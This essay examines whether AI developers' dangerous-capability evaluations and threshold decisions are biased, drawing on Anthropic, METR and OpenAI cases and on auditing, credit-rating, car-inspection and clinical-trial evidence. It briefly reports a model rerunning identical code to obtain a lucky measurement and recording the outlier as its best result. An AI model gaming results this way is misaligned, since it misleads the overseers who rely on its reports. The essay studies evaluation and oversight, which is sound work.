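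Some outside critics were harsher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, argued that 50% was the wrong cutoff for a rule-out, because even a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold means nobody has ruled it out. He suspected that the follow-ups had reminded people how important it was not to say yes. He also quoted Peter Barnett, a critic of current capability evaluations, who called the decision "totally against the spirit of the original RSP" and thought the original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing level of safeguards, but objected that the same process would not reliably give the right answer for a more capable model.

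Anthropic's choices did not all favor a low estimate:

| Choice in assessing Opus 4.6 | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Counting the best score from any version of the model | Makes the model look more capable |
| Trying an experimental scaffold | Makes it look more capable |
| Surveying a broad group instead of only heavy users | Probably makes it look less capable |
| Offering "below 50%" as the lowest answer | Hides moderate probabilities |
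| Following up only the higher answers | Makes it look less capable |
| Tightening the standard in a biology trial | Makes a positive finding harder to reach |

The first two choices affected the automated tests, which were no longer used to decide anything about automated research, but the next three affected the survey, which was. A biased process would leave this pattern, but at least one of the three survey choices had a good justification. Surveying a broader group than heavy users gives a fairer picture of the whole company, because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate.

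In the biology trial, experts used the model to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical failures. Anthropic had earlier said that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning. For Opus 4.6 it lowered that limit to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people meet in a real laboratory. The change made no difference because participants averaged 6.6 failures, above both limits. Participants using the previous model averaged 5.6, much closer to the old limit than to the new one. Mowshowitz found it suspicious that scores rose on harmless biology tests but not on dangerous ones. Participants had three days with Opus 4.6 and four with its predecessor, which may explain some of the difference.

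### The same question in later Claude models

Anthropic's revised policy set a much higher threshold for automated research. A model had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic first applied this threshold in April 2026, to Claude Mythos Preview. The company combined scores from hundreds of benchmarks into one index and compared the recent pace of improvement with the earlier pace. The recent pace was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the company divided the two periods.

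A steady pace of improvement would have ruled out that the model had reached the threshold, but a faster pace did not show whether AI had caused the acceleration. Anthropic attributed the gains to other factors and concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason was that staff used the model every day and it did not seem close to replacing them. In one example, the model reran identical code to get a lucky measurement, then recorded an outlier as its new best result. The Responsible Scaling Officer made the judgment, and Anthropic acknowledged that its basis was hard to explain to outsiders.

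Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic did not follow up with them this time, but wrote that it suspected a conversation would lower the numbers. Those five were about 28% of respondents. Before follow-up, 31% had given a high answer for the far less capable Opus 4.6. The surveys were small and their questions differed slightly, so they were probably too imprecise to detect the difference between the two models.

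Anthropic kept the same verdict as its models improved. Its August Risk Report rated the danger from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was still well below the level of its human researchers and engineers.

The disagreement with outsiders then sharpened. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had examined confidential evidence for a wider investigation and could publish little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic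 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration.

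That same week, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The statement appeared in its registration statement, which US companies file before selling shares to the public (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the redacted report. She interpreted that report and the July version of Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold.

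When Anthropic released its latest models on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), it again did not declare that they had crossed a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz objected to this decision but accepted the company's judgment that the model was below its threshold for novel biological weapons.

Part of this dispute is about how to read the threshold. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times the old one. In April, Anthropic stressed that it cared about AI's own contribution, which in this example falls short of a doubling. By Cotra's account, the July policy's threshold is met if the overall pace has doubled and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI, as would be the case here.

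The burden of proof matters as much. A range from 1.3 to 3 neither establishes nor rules out that progress has doubled. In biology in 2025, Anthropic treated failure to rule out a capability as enough for a positive finding. But for automated research in 2026, it kept a negative finding while conceding that its confidence was falling.

A company that omits a known risk from a share offering can face lawsuits, while omitting it from a model report carries less legal risk. The filing to investors and the threshold decision do not contradict each other, since "may imminently meet" implies that the company had not yet met the threshold. But the warning to investors was at least as prominent as anything the threshold decision required.

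### When developers found a danger

Developers have also treated models as dangerous without proof that they were. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The company said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires those safeguards. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-funded randomized trial.

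Anthropic built filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Staff across many teams had to install the filters, keep them fast and inexpensive to run, and handle complaints from customers whose legitimate requests were blocked. A company that always decided close cases in its own favor seems unlikely to have taken on this work.

Anthropic did ease the same policy's requirement for stronger protection against theft of the model. Eight days before the release, it revised the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky recalled that staff had disagreed about whether the standard was meant to cover such insiders, and he thought the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available. A developer can therefore make a positive finding less burdensome by narrowing the obligations it triggers, without changing the evaluation.

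Anthropic also found the obligation harder to carry out than to announce. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters and changed its past risk rating for known weapons as a result. The positive finding had been in force for at least most of that time, so customers and regulators who relied on it were less protected than they thought.

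OpenAI took a similar approach to biology in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could use a computer, as High in biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, again as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to receive that rating.

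The second decision led to a dispute over the obligations. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required against a model acting on its own harmful goals. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that combined High cybersecurity skill with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

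On OpenAI's reading, the extra safeguards were triggered only if the findings on hacking and independence were both positive. The pressure to miss a capability could then shift from the hacking judgment to the independence judgment, which outsiders watch less closely. The dispute does not show that this happened, since OpenAI may have been right about the model.

In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its early-warning threshold for cybersecurity, and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on hard problems, had reached one for biological and other weapons. These findings are less burdensome for Google because it deliberately sets early-warning thresholds below the level it considers critical.

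Most of these positive findings occurred at levels where the developer had a workable response or could build one. Anthropic declared none at the two thresholds that would have forced it to slow down unilaterally. One would expect this pattern whether or not the burden of the obligations influenced the findings, because the heaviest obligations apply to the most extreme capabilities, which models reach last. OpenAI's finding that Astra met its Critical level is an important exception, although the safeguards turned out to be manageable.

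Mythos Preview is a different kind of exception. Anthropic's policy set no threshold for hacking, so the company could have released the model to everyone without breaking a commitment. But because the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. The company gave up sales, at least temporarily, and said its policy did not require the restriction.

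### Do the published results support the verdicts?

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, argued that the companies' evaluation reports mostly did not support their claims. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published scores, many of them high, and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, usually without explaining why those scores implied safety. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but did not say how it had reached that judgment or what result would have changed it. He also argued that the companies' elicitation was too weak and they published too little for outsiders to tell how much this weakness mattered.

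This criticism is about reasoning, so it holds even if every verdict was right. The companies' one fair answer is that a full explanation of a biological test could help an attacker. That does not excuse thin explanations of tests in coding or AI research, and a company can still state in advance what score would count as a positive result.

Eight months later, Anthropic addressed part of the complaint in its account of Opus 4.6. For most tests it gave the purpose, the threshold, the equivalent in hours of expert work, and the result. But its verdict on automated research no longer depended on those tests, and the survey that replaced them had no cutoff. Anthropic wrote only that it would broadly expect many yes answers, across most or all of its departments, for a model that had crossed the capability threshold. Stein-Perlman's question about what would change the company's mind therefore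 remained open for the survey, which was the evidence that counted most.

METR reached a similar view in its closer reviews of the evidence. It also examined the report Anthropic published as a precaution on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

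Both of METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 thus relied partly on experience after release, which Anthropic could not have had when it made its decision. The model's safe record makes the verdict more likely to have been correct, but it does not show that the evidence at the time was sufficient. Waiting for such a record also does not help evaluators in the most important case, the public release of the first truly dangerous model.

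Anthropic responded to some of the criticism by giving METR additional internal evidence that pointed toward lower risk, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its summary of the survey. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report conceded objections without changing its conclusions. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review.

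### The incentive to exaggerate danger

Some critics suspect the opposite bias, toward overstating danger. A developer that warns about its own model attracts attention, implies that its technology is powerful, and may persuade governments to adopt rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Anthropic does regularly combine warnings with calls for stronger rules. In its report on Mythos Preview, the company called it "alarming" that the world seemed likely to develop superhuman AI without better safety mechanisms across the industry.

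One early warning about a model now looks excessive. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of possible misuse, and the decision brought the company wide publicity. Nine months later it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 is very weak by present standards. But this does not prove that OpenAI exaggerated the risk, since it could have been honestly cautious about a new technology.

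Newer announcements also mix warnings of danger with promotion. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model would be dangerous without safeguards. In the same announcement, it boasted that Mythos 5, with only high-level human guidance, had trained a scientific model that beat one recently published in *Science* despite being a hundred times smaller. A reader could take the warning as further proof of the product's capability.

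A developer can most easily exaggerate a model's danger when outsiders can't check the claim and the developer has to do little about it. "We cannot rule it out" is almost impossible for outsiders to check, because no later discovery can refute it. Anthropic's 2025 decision on Opus 4 may have earned the company a reputation for responsibility when nobody could prove it wrong. But the decision didn't meet the second condition, because the safeguards cost money and annoyed paying customers.

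Claims about hacking are easier to check, because if a model finds flaws in an operating system, the company that maintains the system can confirm them. So Anthropic could not easily have invented its findings about Mythos Preview, but it could still have overstated how much harm a wider release would cause. Limiting the model to a few partners cost Anthropic revenue but made access more desirable to everyone else.

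The two suspicions are compatible, because a developer might exaggerate dangers when the publicity is worth more than the safeguards cost and play them down when a finding would stop its work. In the earlier formula for the developer's cutoff, the direction of the bias depends on whether A, the gain from a positive finding, exceeds K, the cost of the obligation. Such a developer would speak freely about hacking, where buyers value the skill and the policy requires nothing, and would be much more reluctant to declare a threshold that requires a pause. Anthropic's record up to early 2026 fits that description, but it is equally consistent with honest reporting on models that developed hacking skill before other dangerous capabilities.

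Karnofsky's account helps somewhat to tell these apart, because he describes pressure in only one direction and at particular thresholds. He also worried that a company that slowed down alone on uncertain evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm. If he is right, people inside Anthropic expected a major declaration of danger to damage the company's credibility. That makes deliberate exaggeration less likely at the highest thresholds, though not in product launches.

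### Judging the decisions without knowing the truth

Nobody knows whether Opus 4.6, given the best possible tools, could have replaced an entry-level researcher, or whether Opus 4 would have helped a novice build a weapon if Anthropic had released it without filters. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either verdict was right, but they can judge whether a developer collected evidence evenly, said in advance what would count as a positive result, and matched its confidence to what it found. The Opus 4.6 survey was clearly flawed on these points, even if it gave the right answer.

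The series of negative findings on automated research is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Each new Claude model was generally at least as capable as the last, so if Mythos 5.2 is below a fixed threshold, the earlier models almost certainly were too. Under a fixed threshold, the whole series therefore amounts to one uncertain judgment about the newest model. The threshold also rose in February, so the verdicts before and after that date are not directly comparable.

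Comparisons with a less conflicted evaluator are more informative, and METR's November review comes closest to providing one. METR and Anthropic worked from much of the same private evidence. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagreed about whether those models had crossed the early warning threshold, the judgment that has consequences under the policy. If obligations distort findings, the disagreement should be about that judgment.

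This is one comparison, and METR is not entirely neutral, since it exists to warn about dangerous AI and depends on developers for access. The two organizations may also have agreed on the probability that the threshold had been crossed. If both had put it at 40%, METR could fairly have called a crossing plausible while Anthropic fairly declined to declare one. Separating a difference in belief from a difference in cutoff would require each organization to publish its probability estimate before knowing what the other had concluded.

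## Evidence from audits, inspections and credit ratings

One disagreement between METR and Anthropic is little evidence of how much an evaluator's stake in the result distorts the findings. Pollution auditors, rating agencies and car inspectors have made thousands of comparable judgments, and researchers have checked some of them against independent measurements or later events. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers also changed who chose and paid the auditors, and measured the effect on their reports.

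### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

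*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement. Of the 473 plants, the researchers left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233, picked at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the readings by making unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to measure the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

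Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The backchecks showed that 29% of audit readings at these plants falsely placed pollution below the legal limit. About 56% of readings were within the limit in the backchecks, compared with about 85% in the audits, so the auditors reported only about a third of the true violations.

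For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the backchecks found 59%. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the backchecks found only 19%. Plants cleaning up just enough to comply can't explain this bunching, because the backchecks would then have bunched too. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors who measured honestly and changed only the bad results would have had no reason to hide those plants, so many auditors were probably inventing an unremarkable number.

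Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. By the same calculation as before, they reported about 86% of true violations instead of about 35%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of their particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

### The same auditors under two systems

Nine of the 42 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 of the 34 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at a plant under the old one. Without this comparison, the new system might have looked effective only because it attracted more honest or more skilled auditors. The comparison also makes it unlikely that the higher fee worked by giving firms more resources, because extra resources would have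 improved their audits at all their plants.

This result uses audit reports alone. A stricter measure subtracts the backcheck reading from each audit reading to account for any real difference in pollution. On that measure, the effect within firms was somewhat smaller than the overall effect and not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the overall one.

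If AI evaluators respond the same way, changing whom they depend on would reduce bias more than recruiting more conscientious people. With that change, the current evaluators might be good enough.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and her coauthors also doubt that the parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business, even if a central pool paid the fees. If nobody checked the readings, auditors could keep a higher fee and skip the measurements.

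Two weaker comparisons suggest that pay for accuracy and backchecks each had some effect. Reported pollution under the new arrangement rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. But these auditors had reported more pollution than the others from the start, so pay for accuracy cannot explain the whole improvement. Auditors also became more accurate at their plants under the old system after one of those plants was backchecked, presumably because they realized it could happen again.

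### What the plants did

Plants under the new arrangement cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was more than ten times the limit.

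Another part of the project raised government inspections from two to four a year. In a preliminary analysis, Duflo and colleagues found that the plants inspected more often received more citations but did not significantly reduce their pollution. They suggest that the threat of sanctions was still too remote. Better information about a danger may therefore do little to reduce it unless a serious response is likely to follow.

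About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, although the state could close them for failing to do so. Some had a legitimate reason, such as doubt about whether the rule applied to them, but the dirtiest plants under the old system seem to have been especially likely to skip the audit. More truthful auditing did not significantly change how many plants submitted audits. This is mild evidence against the fear that accurate tests make companies avoid testing, but AI developers have more freedom than these plants to decide what to test.

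Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015. The experiment lasted only two years, so it could not show whether auditors and backcheckers would eventually learn to collude.

### Two divisions of one rating agency

Most dangerous capability evaluations take place inside the company that built the model, so a comparison within one company is in some ways more relevant than the Gujarat experiment. Griffin and Tang made such a comparison at a leading credit rating agency in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011). They studied collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), pools of debt that banks divide into slices of different risk and sell to investors. The safest slices usually carried the top rating, AAA.

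The agency's ratings division dealt with the banks and had to help bring in their business as well as judge their products. A separate surveillance division monitored each collateralized debt obligation (CDO) after the sale. Both divisions used the same computer model, but each estimated the inputs itself, such as how sound the underlying debts were and how likely they were to default together.

Griffin and Tang compared the two divisions' figures for 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007, using surveillance reports dated within 180 days of the original rating. The surveillance division was more pessimistic. It rated the underlying debts at least one notch worse for 37% of the CDOs and at least one notch better for only 10%. Its estimate of how strongly defaults would cluster was 15% higher on average. Overall, it estimated the average pool's risk to be about 5% higher.

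Later downgrades partly supported the surveillance division's estimates. AAA slices were downgraded more severely where it had estimated more clustering than the ratings division. The odds of a worse downgrade doubled for each extra unit on the agency's clustering measure, but the average gap between the divisions was only 0.116 units, or about 9% higher odds. Their disagreement about the soundness of the debts did not predict downgrades.

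The agency also seems to have ignored its surveillance division's findings. By that division's figures, about one CDO in five had at least one AAA slice that failed the agency's own test for the rating. Arthur Andersen's leaders had similarly overruled their internal experts on Enron. An AI developer that sets up an independent internal team could get more accurate findings and still not act on them.

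The surveillance division worked later and may have had newer information, and nobody assigned staff to the two divisions at random. Griffin and Tang found similar gaps for pools that were already complete and for years before the 2007 crisis, which makes timing a less likely explanation. But the gap in estimated clustering was close to zero in the early years and grew only from 2005 to 2007. If the conflict of interest existed throughout, something else, perhaps the boom in CDO sales, must have increased its effect.

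### Does it matter who pays?

Rating agencies originally charged investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers, the organizations that borrow the money, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds that gave S&P a greater conflict of interest, meaning those expected to bring higher fees or those with weaker credit. A general change in S&P's standards would probably have affected other bonds too.

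Higher ratings are not always less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that once agencies charged issuers, they became better and faster at predicting defaults, relative to investor-paid agencies. It interprets the increase in ratings that Jiang and his coauthors found as a sign that ratings became more informative. One possible reason is that issuers share more information with an agency they have hired. AI developers likewise give the deepest access to evaluators they have invited, so an evaluator who depends on a developer may be both more biased and better informed.

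Newer research compares the large agencies, which issuers pay, with Egan-Jones, a smaller agency that investors pay. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* found that, among companies with the same S&P rating, those that Egan-Jones rated lower than S&P did were riskier, and concluded that S&P had inflated some of its ratings. But Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found no consistent advantage for either way of paying. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

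Investors can also have reasons to want high ratings. Some are allowed to hold only well-rated bonds, or must set aside less capital for them, but still want high returns. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which would suit such clients. In an experiment described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants tended to give ratings that suited the investor they were working for. This bias was weaker when the company they rated had sophisticated investors, who were likely to scrutinize the rating.

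The amount of business at stake may matter more than who pays. Efing and Hau (2013) found in *Structured Debt Ratings* that rating agencies in Europe gave better ratings to securities from issuers that brought them more business overall. The favoritism was strongest before the subprime crisis and for the securities with the worst collateral, where an accurate rating would have hurt the issuer most.

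### Competition and leniency in car inspections

Evaluators also face pressure when a client can take its business to a more lenient rival. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied this pressure using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 11,423 stations in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't attract drivers by charging less. Most also repair cars and want drivers to come back. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

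Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since about 7% of cars fail, this amounts to roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The average effect is small, but it varied in ways that suggest deliberate leniency:

| Tests compared | Change in pass rate per additional nearby station, in percentage points |
|---|---|
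| Cars from model years 1996–2000, easier to pass falsely | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 onward, harder to pass falsely | about 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations open for a year or less | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch stations less | about 0 |

Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. The number of nearby stations is not random, but Bennett and his coauthors controlled for location and for each car's age, model and mileage. Differences between neighborhoods would not easily explain why competition affected a 2000 model but not a 2001 model.

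The individual inspectors had little to gain, since nearly all earned hourly wages and undercover operations rarely found them taking bribes. Earlier research found that inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new station. Like the comparison of the same audit firms in Gujarat, this finding suggests that the organization affects the verdict more than the individual's character does.

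Competition explains only part of the leniency. Earlier studies of older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed, far more than a few extra competitors could account for. Careful regulation may not remove the effect of competition. Sweden designed its inspection market to discourage leniency, but Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, analyzed 22.5 million tests and still found more leniency where competition was stronger.

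Stricter thresholds may also produce fewer failures than a regulator expects. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found far fewer vehicle emissions results just above the legal limit than just below it. When a state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that credit rating agencies raised their ratings of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) above what their own models supported when a competitor had made more lenient assumptions. AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. A second opinion may therefore add little protection if the company under review chooses both reviewers, as AI developers usually do.

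### Reputation, liability and rotation

Griffin and Tang cite a 2007 review by Hamid Mehran and René Stulz, which concluded that large studies of conflicts of interest in finance often found milder effects than journalists and politicians claimed. One possible reason is that rating agencies, like accounting firms, depend on their reputation for honesty. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes this argument but notes that several studies found that the way agencies charge affects their ratings.

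Duflo and her coauthors found some signs that reputation mattered even in Gujarat's old system, where auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They expect it to matter more in markets with only a few large firms, such as financial auditing, because each firm has more to lose. But they add that recent American history suggests even these firms do not report reliably without a regulator watching them. S&P's record against Egan-Jones is probably better evidence that reputation matters, since S&P was more accurate even though issuers paid it.

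Legal penalties work only if cheating is likely to be discovered. New York officials audited inspection stations nearly 7,000 times in 2010, revoking 66 licenses and suspending 109. This may have prevented worse abuse, but it did not stop stations from becoming more lenient when they had more competitors. Gujarat could already strike off dishonest auditors before the experiment, but few auditors had reason to expect anyone to repeat their measurements. Auditors reported more truthfully in the first year of the new arrangement, even though the researchers had announced no penalty for inaccuracy. The chance of discovery may have contributed, but random assignment and central payment began at the same time.

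Mandatory rotation, which requires a client to change auditors every few years, addresses the gradual drift that Moore and Tetlock's group described in accounting. A new auditor can object to a doubtful practice without admitting an earlier mistake. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission spoke in favor of rotation during the debate over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress did not require it.

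Gujarat required plants to rotate auditors, with no firm allowed to audit the same plant more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common. Rotation is therefore not enough when clients choose the next auditor. It could even make a lenient reputation more valuable, because auditors have to find new clients more often. However, the rule applied to every plant, so the experiment cannot show whether auditing would have been worse without it.

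Rotation can also discard useful experience. Duflo and her coauthors note that a financial auditor must learn each client's books, so it may be better to keep an auditor in place for several years. An AI evaluator likewise has to learn a developer's models and tools. Replacing an experienced team could remove a bias but weaken elicitation, and either bias or weak elicitation can cause evaluators to miss dangerous capabilities.

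### How AI evaluation differs

| Setting | How others can check the finding | Clients | Repeat business | Cost of a positive finding to the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat pollution audits | Measure the same plant again within days | At most 15 plants a year per audit team | Yearly, for up to three years in a row | From a warning letter to closure |
| Credit ratings | Wait for downgrades and defaults | Many issuers, some very large | Frequent for large issuers | More expensive borrowing, or a failed sale |
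| New York car tests | Test the car again elsewhere | About 600 tests a year at an average station | Yearly tests, plus repairs | Repairs, with a possible waiver after $450 |
| Outside AI evaluations | Repeat the test, though a second failure proves little | A few frontier developers | With each major model, sometimes within weeks | Safeguards, restricted sales or a delay |

In Gujarat, a backcheck could show whether a low pollution reading was right. When an AI backcheck also finds no dangerous capability, the model may still have one. AI evaluators who understate a danger are therefore harder to catch, so reputation and penalties restrain them less. AI backchecks do have the advantage that a developer can keep an exact copy of the model for the second team, whereas a plant's pollution changes from day to day.

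There are few AI developers, so an outside evaluator may have only three or four possible clients and would suffer badly from losing one. The European ratings suggest that agencies favor the clients that matter most to them. But few organizations can evaluate dangerous capabilities well, so a developer has fewer lenient evaluators to choose from than a New York driver does. For METR and AISI, access to unreleased models may be more valuable than any fee, and a developer can withdraw access as easily as it can stop paying.

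A positive finding also costs an AI developer far more than it costs a driver or an inspection station. Suppose a driver spends $2,200 a year on service and repairs, and the station keeps half of that as profit. An 11% lower chance of the driver returning then costs the station at most about $120 in the next year. If stakes that small make stations lenient, the prospect of holding back a major AI model could create much stronger pressure to be lenient.

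However, these studies mostly compare evaluators who depend on their clients to different degrees. The K/B rule predicts that bias increases as the obligation becomes more expensive, and the studies do not show by how much. Bindler and Hjalmarsson's Old Bailey study is better evidence on this, because the penalty changed while the jury system stayed largely the same.

Gujarat's 29% false-compliance rate is also a poor estimate of the rate at AI developers. Many of the Gujarat auditors apparently invented readings, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. AI evaluators may also worry more about the harm a model could do than an auditor worries about one plant's pollution. But a developer's own evaluators depend on it for their salaries and careers, so they are less independent than an auditor who can find other clients. Assigning outside evaluators at random and paying them centrally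 could make them more independent, but in-house evaluators would still depend on the developer.

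## Evidence from clinical trials

Drug companies often design, pay for and analyze the trials of their own products, much as AI developers evaluate their own models. Most research on bias in trials concerns benefits, which the company usually wants to find. The search for side effects is a closer parallel to a dangerous capability evaluation, because in both the company hopes to find nothing serious.

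A small trial is more likely to miss a drug's real effects, which is a problem for a company trying to show benefits but helps one that would rather not find harms. Suppose a drug doubles the rate of heart attacks from 1% to 2%. A trial with 500 patients in each group would show a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time, while one with 4,000 in each group would show it about 95% of the time. A company that preferred not to know could run the smaller trial and report every result honestly.

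### Blinded and unblinded assessors

In a blinded trial, some or all of the people involved don't know which treatment each patient received. The best way to measure the effect of blinding is to have a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) found 21 trials that had done this, with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was.

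The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). An odds ratio here is the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a figure below 1 means that the treatment helped. If blinded assessors got an odds ratio of 0.80, a modest benefit, unblinded assessors would typically get about 0.51.

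The counts behind this figure are more relevant to AI evaluation because they record treatment failures, which an assessor hoping the treatment works would rather not find. Unblinded assessors recorded 421 failures among treated patients, 35% fewer than the 649 recorded by blinded assessors. In the control groups they recorded 563, 18% fewer than the blinded assessors' 686. The gap was larger among treated patients, where failures would count against the new treatment.

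A few wrong verdicts were enough to produce this distortion. In the typical trial with the necessary data, the two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients, and changing the verdicts on about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. A reviewer who rechecked 20 patients at random would have about a 54% chance of finding none of those verdicts (0.97^20).

The bias varied a lot, and in six of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones. Assessors who were more involved in the trial were not significantly more biased, although 21 trials are too few to rule out such a link. By 2025 the same method had been applied to 43 trials. The average exaggeration was smaller, at 29%, but it was 43% in industry-funded trials. Assessors' expectations can also bias them against a new treatment. In trials that compared a new oral form of a drug with the established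 intravenous form, unblinded assessors favored the intravenous one.

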